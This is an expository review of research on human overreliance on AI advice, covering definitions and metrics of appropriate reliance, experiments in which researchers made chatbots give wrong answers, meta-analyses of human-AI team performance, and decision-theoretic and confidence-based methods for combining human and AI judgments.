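# Overreliance on AI in human-AI collaboration: how it is measured, how it lowers joint performance, and what it costs to prevent

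## What overreliance is and how a human-AI team is scored

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It can happen wherever a system recommends and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked or a programmer accepts suggested code. Policymakers often want a person to make the decision so that someone can catch the system's mistakes, but people frequently accept them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Their definition of overreliance is slightly wider and also covers handing a task to a system that should not have it.

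The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers ultimately care about joint performance, the quality of the final answers that the person and the AI produce together. They call it complementarity when joint performance is higher than either the person or the AI would reach alone.

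These ideas are older than chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues trace them to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people use automated machinery and distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help). The term automation bias, which means giving too much weight to automated advice, comes from the same field, human factors. In 2004 Lee and See discussed misuse and disuse in a paper on trust in automation, and their definition of trust is still the usual one. They gave examples of inappropriate reliance but never explicitly defined appropriate reliance, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Later researchers have defined it in several incompatible ways.

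### Trust and reliance

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is an act that an experimenter can observe, since the person either follows the advice or doesn't. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and turn down one recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

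The distinction matters because many studies use questionnaires, which are cheap to run. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much participants said they relied on an AI with how often they actually followed its recommendations. The correlation was moderate (r = .425), and the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who report relying on a system do tend to follow it more, but a researcher with only the questionnaire would know rather little about who followed which recommendations. Even a perfect record of who followed the advice would not show whether they should have followed it.

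### Four outcomes, two definitions

Judging reliance requires knowing both whether the person followed the AI's advice and whether the advice was right, which gives four combinations. Schoeffer and colleagues call following advice "adherence" and rejecting it "overriding".

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct adherence | Wrong overriding (underreliance) |
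| **AI is wrong** | Wrong adherence (overreliance) | Correct overriding |

In a yes-or-no task, the cell also determines whether the final answer is correct, because a person who rejects a wrong "yes" can only answer "no", which is right. With more than two options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

The table also shows why the rate at which people follow advice is a poor score on its own. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and a person follows it seven times. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final answers are right. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, only four final answers are right. The person follows the AI 70% of the time in both cases, but the cases differ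 in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

So far overreliance has meant the lower left cell, wrong advice that the person accepts. About half the literature uses a stricter definition, which counts accepting wrong advice only if the person would have done better alone. Suppose a woman is sorting hotel reviews into genuine and fake. She thinks a fake review is genuine, the AI also labels it genuine, and she answers "genuine". She has overrelied under the loose definition but not under the strict one, since she would have made the same mistake without the AI. She correctly suspects that the next review is fake but accepts the AI's label of "genuine", which is overreliance under both definitions.

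*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the loose and strict definitions across all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. The loose definition classifies every combination as overreliance, underreliance or appropriate reliance. The strict definition covers only the four in which just one of the first answer and the advice is right, and the person's final answer is one of those two.

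Schemmer and colleagues defend the strict version partly on ethical grounds. They argue that it is worse for an AI to lead a physician to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis than to fail to correct a missed one. That seems right about the harm the AI causes. But if the physician is there as a safeguard against the AI, the loose count is the relevant one, because the error reaches the patient in both cases.

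Researchers have not agreed on which view to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten used the loose view, ten used the strict one, and two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Overreliance rates from these different groups of studies therefore can't be compared directly.

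### Asking for an answer first

To apply the strict definition, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone. The standard method comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question unaided, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer that may differ from the first. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this method.

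Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on this design, using only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. A low RAIR indicates underreliance. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A low RSR indicates overreliance in the strict sense. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on each.

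An invented example shows the arithmetic. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

RAIR is 20/24, or 0.83. RSR is 6/12, or 0.50. Alone, the person would have got 68 questions right (56 + 12). With the AI's help, the person got 82 right, which is also more than the AI's 80, so the team achieved complementarity.

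The overreliance rate is 70% under the loose definition (the person accepted wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases) and 50% under the strict one (6 of 12). *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests for whether reliance is excessive, and they give different results for this team, which does better than either member alone. The first test is whether people accept advice more often than the system is right. By that test the team is overreliant, because the final answer matches the AI's in 90 of 100 cases and the AI's accuracy is 80%. The second is whether people accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than correct ones. By that test the team is not overreliant, since the rates are 70% and 95%. The third is whether people give up right answers for wrong advice more readily than they give up wrong answers for right advice. The team is not overreliant by that test either, with rates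 of 50% and 83%.

Two simpler measures are common in this literature, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which is 90% here. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, which is 26 of 36 here, or 72%. Neither depends on whether the AI was right, so they measure how much people rely on the AI but not how well they do so.

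Real values can differ a lot from the invented ones. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people recruited online each judged 16 hotel reviews, with a small bonus for each correct answer. In the group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. These participants mostly kept their first answers, so underreliance was the larger problem. Their accuracy was 55.50% before the advice and 53.94% after it. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's advice. Its RAIR was higher, at 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Its RSR was 69.45%, not measurably different from the first group's. Neither group reached complementarity.

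These figures don't show the rates to expect in everyday use. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the experimenters picked the reviews so that half its advice would be wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no more accurate than guessing, so participants who noticed this during the task would have been sensible to ignore it.

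Schoeffer and colleagues object to this design because many real decisions include no independent first answer, as the advice is on the screen from the start, and because people may anchor on their first answer. Showing the task and advice together avoids both problems, but RAIR and RSR then can't be calculated because the experiment doesn't record what the participant would have answered alone.

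### When a team beats the AI

Whichever definition one prefers, the effect on joint performance comes down to three numbers. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the team's accuracy on those cases, and *w* the team's accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong. Joint accuracy *J* is the weighted average:

J = p·c + (1−p)·w

The AI alone scores p. The team beats it when p·c + (1−p)·w > p, and moving p·c to the right-hand side gives

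(1−p)·w > p·(1−c)

The left side of the inequality is the AI's errors that the person corrects, and the right side is the AI's correct answers that the person changes to wrong ones. For yes-or-no tasks, this means that correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones, which follows from the accounting identities in Schoeffer and colleagues. Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person alone, but when the AI is the stronger of the two, any team that satisfies the inequality already does.

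In the invented table p = 0.8. The team is right on 76 of the 80 cases with good advice, so c = 0.95, and on 6 of the 20 cases with bad advice, so w = 0.3. Then J = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. The person corrects six of the AI's errors and spoils four of its correct answers, so the team gets two more cases right than the AI alone. If the person instead kept the right answer in only 2 of the 12 cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, RSR would drop from 0.50 to 0.17, w would drop to 0.1, and J would be 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78. The team would then do worse than the AI alone, although still ten points better than the person alone. With these values of p and c, the team matches the AI alone when w = 0.2.

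Even if the person had kept every correct first answer, *w* would have risen only to 0.6, because their first answer was right in only 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong. The task is yes-or-no, so in the other eight cases the person and the AI gave the same wrong answer, and nothing prompted the person to reconsider. A person can be a weak safeguard because they give way too easily or because they struggle with the same cases as the AI, and RSR measures only the first of these.

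The condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. If c stays at 0.95 and the AI's accuracy rises to 90%, the person must correct 45% of its errors to break even. At 95% accuracy, the person must correct 95% of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference well within chance. If w were 0.4 and the AI were right 80% of the time, the team would be more accurate than the AI alone only if c were above 0.9.

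A person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones can't outperform the AI alone on average. Suppose this person follows a share *a* of recommendations regardless of quality. In a yes-or-no task, c is then a and w is 1−a, and the condition becomes (1−p)(1−a) > p(1−a), which is false for any AI better than chance. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is 70% accurate and a person who follows it 70% of the time at random. Their expected accuracy is 58%, and the best this person can do is accept everything and score 70%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if an AI's errors show no pattern a human could detect, the sensible policy is to follow it always or never, depending on who is better on average. A person who rightly follows such an AI will still accept all its wrong answers, and a case-by-case count will record each as overreliance.

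In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to the usual definition, which they think leads to contradictions. The 78% team, for example, seems to have relied too little, since it would have matched the AI's 80% by accepting all the advice. Yet 18 of its 22 errors were wrong advice that the person accepted, which suggests it relied too much. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of going with the AI when person and AI disagree (30 of 36 cases for this team, or 83%). They treat choosing which recommendations to follow as a separate skill, and measure the losses from each against what a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve with the same information. On that view, telling the 78% team to trust the AI less would be bad advice unless the team also learned when to do so.

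This scoring assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output may be partly correct or a matter of judgment, so it doesn't clearly fit any cell. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They can also replace outcome measures, which are based on people's final answers, with process measures, which are based on how people work, such as what they copy and edit.

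The formula for J also has no term for effort, so a person could raise w by checking every answer from scratch, even though the AI would then save them no effort. Psychologists call the mental effort that a task or interface demands its cognitive load. The common measure is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance. Several remedies for overreliance work by increasing cognitive load. For example, a cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, such as delaying the advice or asking for their own answer first. The answer-first experiment includes such a step, so it may well record less overreliance than the same people would show with an assistant that answers immediately.

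## What people do when a chatbot is deliberately wrong

Chatbots usually answer without first asking people to commit to an answer of their own. Two sets of experiments from 2026 recreate that situation with advice the researchers knew to be wrong. The experiments show directly that wrong advice can lead people to give up a right answer, or to make an error where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". Wrong advice may also leave people so confident in an error that they never recheck it. This last effect is partly an inference, because the researchers measured confidence but not rechecking.

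### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can say so, which is often better than guessing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, offered that option in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text because a language model is likely to make up answers about them. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

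In the first experiment (314 participants), one group could send each question to the model before answering and the other had no AI. The group without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and the group with access declined 6%. Blank responses and random typing counted as declining, but a hedged guess such as "green?" did not. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran a replication with 310 new participants and answers recorded from the first experiment. This time the group without AI declined 44% of the questions, and the group with access declined 3%.

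Those participants chose whether to ask for advice, but many people now see AI answers they didn't request, for example in search results. In the fifth experiment (853 participants), a recorded answer appeared automatically beside each question. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions in each category. The last column is calculated as the remainder.

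| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, unpaid | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| Advice shown, unpaid | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| No advice, paid for accuracy | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| Advice shown, paid for accuracy | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

Among unpaid participants, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 53 percentage points. About 33 of those points correspond to a drop in questions participants declined to answer, and 20 to a drop in right answers. These are net differences between randomly assigned groups, so they don't show what any one person would have done without the advice. A study that recorded only accuracy would have found just the 20-point drop in right answers, because accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

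Paying participants helped somewhat. Among those who saw the advice, paid participants declined to answer more often than unpaid ones and got twice as many answers right. In the two earlier experiments with payment, where advice was optional, paid participants asked for it less often (on 4.93 of six questions rather than 5.44 in one, and on 4.53 rather than 5.27 in the other). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase declining less when AI was available than when it wasn't, but found no such difference in any of the three experiments.

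Most of the effect of the advice remained, however. Under the payment rule, participants do better to decline a question whenever their chance of being right is below 50%, and someone who leaves all six blank loses no money. At the rates in the table, the average paid participant who saw the advice would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for one who didn't. The stakes were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would reduce the effect further.

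### Right answers lost

Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

The scoring makes this less certain, because some of the fall in accuracy may come from people replacing a vague answer with a specific wrong one. The answer key accepts "a car" for the vehicle that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and "green" for the turtle. Someone who had seen none of the films could give those two answers, leave the other four questions blank and score 33%, which is more than the unaided average. A participant who copies "Fiat 500" from the AI may know no less about the film than one who writes "a car", but only the second gets the point. "Green" was also one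 of the three recorded answers to the turtle question, so copying every recorded answer in full would score about 6% on average, compared with the 7.2% scored by unpaid participants who saw the advice automatically.

Reasoning problems provide better evidence, because people can work out the answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

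The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chat, and opened it on just over half the questions. When they opened it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong.

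The 79.8% figure is a rate of overreliance in the loose sense, and it covers only questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions it would answer wrongly, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such questions. Some people would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that the question itself invites.

People working without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, which gives a baseline for how much of the error the advice caused. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they never opened it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, or 31% of the right answers people would have given alone. This is a net figure for a group, but it is a closer measure of overreliance in the strict sense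 than the 79.8%.

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected its answer and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures establish how often people followed wrong advice, but the lack of scrutiny is Shaw and Nave's interpretation, because a final answer doesn't show how much thought went into it. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as having surrendered.

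Participants who reported more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or on a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking (need for cognition), were more likely to reject wrong advice and answer correctly.

In the second experiment (485 participants), a 30-second limit per question lowered accuracy, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). In the third (450 participants), one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. It also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so it was better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier of the chatbot.

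That looks like a large improvement, but the same incentives and feedback also made people better at the problems on their own. The comparison with unaided accuracy is less encouraging:

| | Right without AI | Right when the AI was wrong | Share of unaided right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

Wrong advice led both groups to miss a similar share of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. This estimate is rough because each participant answered only one question without AI. The design also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and only the feedback let participants discover that the chatbot was sometimes wrong.

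### More confidence, right or wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in their third experiment, in which 812 participants rated how confident they were in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence among unpaid participants was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. Among participants paid for accuracy, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, just under double. The abstract's statement that confidence nearly doubled matches the result for paid participants, while the discussion section gives the larger ratio for unpaid ones.

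Press coverage has mixed up these figures further. The headline of Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, doesn't match the rise in confidence from 30% to 76% that the article reports. The article also pairs that rise with a fall from 44% to 3% in the share of questions people declined to answer, but the fall comes from a different experiment. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants declined 17% of questions without AI and 1% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess.

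Participants gave a rating after every question, including those they declined, which may partly explain the low average without AI. But it can't explain much of the gap, because even if unpaid participants had rated every declined question at zero, their average rating for the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

High confidence also helps explain why payment did so little to bring back "I don't know" answers. If a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, a participant who is 74% sure should answer. If the ratings roughly reflect what people believed, paid participants with AI mostly responded sensibly to the incentive, and their mistake was believing the advice.

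In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0, although about half of its answers were wrong. In their third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and the ratings did not differ measurably between questions where the chatbot's advice was right and questions where it was wrong. Still, among answers given with AI available, a confidence rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right.

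Neither paper tested whether people who feel confident in a chatbot's wrong answers leave them unchecked. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, and Shaw and Nave did not give people a later chance to revise their answers. Doubt is usually what prompts people to check an answer, but checking also depends on how much effort it takes and what they gain from it. Confidence ratings alone therefore aren't enough to predict how many errors would go uncorrected in ordinary work.

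### Advice chosen to fail

The researchers chose both the model and the questions in the film experiments so that the AI would be wrong, as Birchtree's blog post *Validate those AI answers, people* points out. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the question about the vehicle in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were frequently right on the others. The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how using AI affects accuracy in general. In the earlier formula for joint accuracy, the film experiments provide evidence about *w*, the team's accuracy when the AI is wrong, but not about how often the AI is wrong.

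Shaw and Nave's chatbot was sometimes right, so their experiment also gives some idea of how much people gain from correct answers. If the chatbot had been right on half the questions, participants' accuracy would have averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time, they would do as well as they did alone. Overreliance can thus be common in an experiment even when access to AI improves accuracy overall, although beating one's own unaided score is an easier test than beating the AI's.

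Marcoccia and colleagues defend their choice of questions by arguing that following good advice is sensible, so only bad advice can reveal undue deference. They argue that the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no way to know that, since they received no feedback and were never told which model gave the advice. Someone who has found chatbots mostly reliable and has never seen *Momo* has a decent reason to accept that the turtle is grey. Whether deference is reasonable depends on what a person could know about the adviser at the time. If the AI had been right, answering would have been better than saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI's advice is usually correct.

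Neither paper compares a wrong chatbot with a wrong human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues rely instead on earlier research, in which people typically moved about a third of the way towards another person's opinion. In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro describes the behaviour in the new experiments as closer to "outsourcing the judgment altogether" than to weighing a second opinion.

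That comparison varies both the adviser and the task. A person who estimates a quantity at 100 can move a third of the way towards an adviser's 130, but can't move part of the way from "no idea" to "a boar". People also don't always defer to AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants had already committed to an answer and mostly kept it when the AI disagreed. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong answer to the same question, but tell one group it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a person.

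## Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but a useful AI is right most of the time, and its correct answers help people. To find out whether a team gains overall, researchers need to score the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. On average, people do better with an AI than without one. But the team scores lower than the better of the two does alone, only partly because of overreliance.

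### The average across studies

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several kinds of AI advice or scored performance in several ways, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons (effect sizes).

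The experiments measured different outcomes, including accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to one scale, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

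Results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, teams tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, teams tended to do much better than people alone (*g* = 0.74) but worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One study in the review shows both patterns. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

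| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation is that people who know more about birds are more likely to know the right answer when the AI is wrong. The three scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

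The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the average was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes it was not distinguishable from zero. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The overall average therefore mostly describes people choosing between options after seeing an AI recommendation. Adding an explanation or a confidence level to the recommendation made no measurable difference.

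Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the comparison with the better party. They did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

Few of the systems in that review were generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier review. Human-AI teams again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

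So the earlier result was not limited to older classifiers. The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap and the studies cover different tasks, so the change isn't evidence of a decline. The newer figures also depend on agents that can misread a paper. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were equally small.

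In the newer studies, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance. The finding is still tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

### Which mistakes put a team below the AI

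Neither review measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but the earlier inequality narrows the possible causes. A team does worse than the AI alone only if the person changes more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Overreliance limits how much the team can improve on the AI, but it can't by itself make the team do worse.

The reverse holds when the person is better than the AI. Someone who ignores the AI scores what they would have scored alone, so the team does worse than the person alone only if the person switches from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. That is overreliance in the strict sense. But the 2024 review found that teams usually gained when the person was better than the AI.

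On this accounting, the average shortfall looks more like underreliance than overreliance. The accounting applies only where the AI gives a complete answer that the person can adopt and where the score is accuracy, but a large part of the decision-making literature meets both conditions.

Accepted wrong advice can still account for most of a team's errors, as it did for the hypothetical team that scored 78%. That team would have beaten the AI by avoiding any three of its 22 errors, either by rejecting wrong advice or by accepting correct advice. Whether to blame overreliance or underreliance depends on which errors the person could realistically have avoided with the information they had.

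### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

The decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues estimates this. It treats each case as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's, and compares the team's actual score (*B*) with three others:

- The *rational baseline* (*R₀*) is the score from always following whichever recommendation is better on average.
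- The *rational benchmark* (*R*) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right in such a case, and picks the better bet.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* (*Rᵐ*) is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. They would use those choices on the cases where the AI has the largest advantage.

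The difference *R* − *R₀* is the most that combining the two recommendations could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for measuring two losses:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

Discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

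In the invented table from earlier, for example, the person and the AI gave different answers to 36 of the 100 questions, and the AI was right on 24 of those. They agreed on the other 64, and 56 of those answers were right whichever of the two the person relied on. The benchmark also requires some visible clue about who is likely to be right, so suppose the person can tell routine questions from unusual ones.

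| Questions on which they disagree | Number | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Unusual | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Always following the AI scores 80 and always following the person scores 68, so the baseline is 80. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on routine questions and the person on unusual ones, and scores 56 + 21 + 9 = 86. Combining the two can therefore add at most six points. This decision-maker follows the AI in 24 of the 36 disagreements, so the appropriate level of reliance is 67%.

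The team that scored 78% followed the AI in 30 of the 36. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 30 times would do so on all 24 routine questions and six of the unusual ones. The AI would be right on a quarter of those six and the person on three quarters of the other six, for an expected score of 56 + 21 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 83. The table compares this team with the earlier one that scored 82%.

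| | 82% team | 78% team |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when they disagree | 26 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Rational benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 85 | 83 |
| Actual score | 82 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 1 point (0.17) | 3 points (0.50) |
| Discrimination loss | 3 points (0.50) | 5 points (0.83) |

Both teams follow the AI more often than the ideal 67%, so both overrely on it by Guo and colleagues' definition. But both lose more by following it in the wrong cases than by following it too often.

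This is why simply telling the 78% team to follow the AI less would be bad advice. The team was right in 22 of the 36 disagreements, the number expected if it had followed the AI in 30 of them at random. If it followed the AI in 24 at random, it would be expected to be right in 20, and its score would fall to 76%. Following the AI in 24 is the appropriate level of reliance only for someone who can use the clue.

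Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance, because the explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that correcting the rate alone would have helped very little, because almost all of the loss was discrimination loss.

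Telling people how accurate the AI is overall can help them follow it at a better rate, but reducing discrimination loss seems to require information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

The framework also shows when a team has little to gain over the AI alone. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was much better than the participants. Always following the AI beat the actual teams in every condition, and the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than always following it. Some of the shortfall in the meta-analyses may come from experiments like this one, where better judgment about when to override the AI could have added almost nothing to the AI's own performance.

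The benchmark is hard to calculate for tasks like these because every review or question is different, so the data don't show how often the AI is right in identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed the ideal decision-maker knew the observed outcomes, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve. They then calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and they report that their conclusions held.

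### Giving people the questions the AI is unsure about

If people can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the AI's confidence might help identify them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Human raters and an AI with a search engine each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters 80.6%.

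Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's judgment wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The combination scored 89.3% overall. They chose the cut-off on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but combinations using a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

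Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict. Showing raters the AI's verdicts, explanations and confidence led to overreliance. The search results and quotations stopped improving accuracy as raters gained practice.

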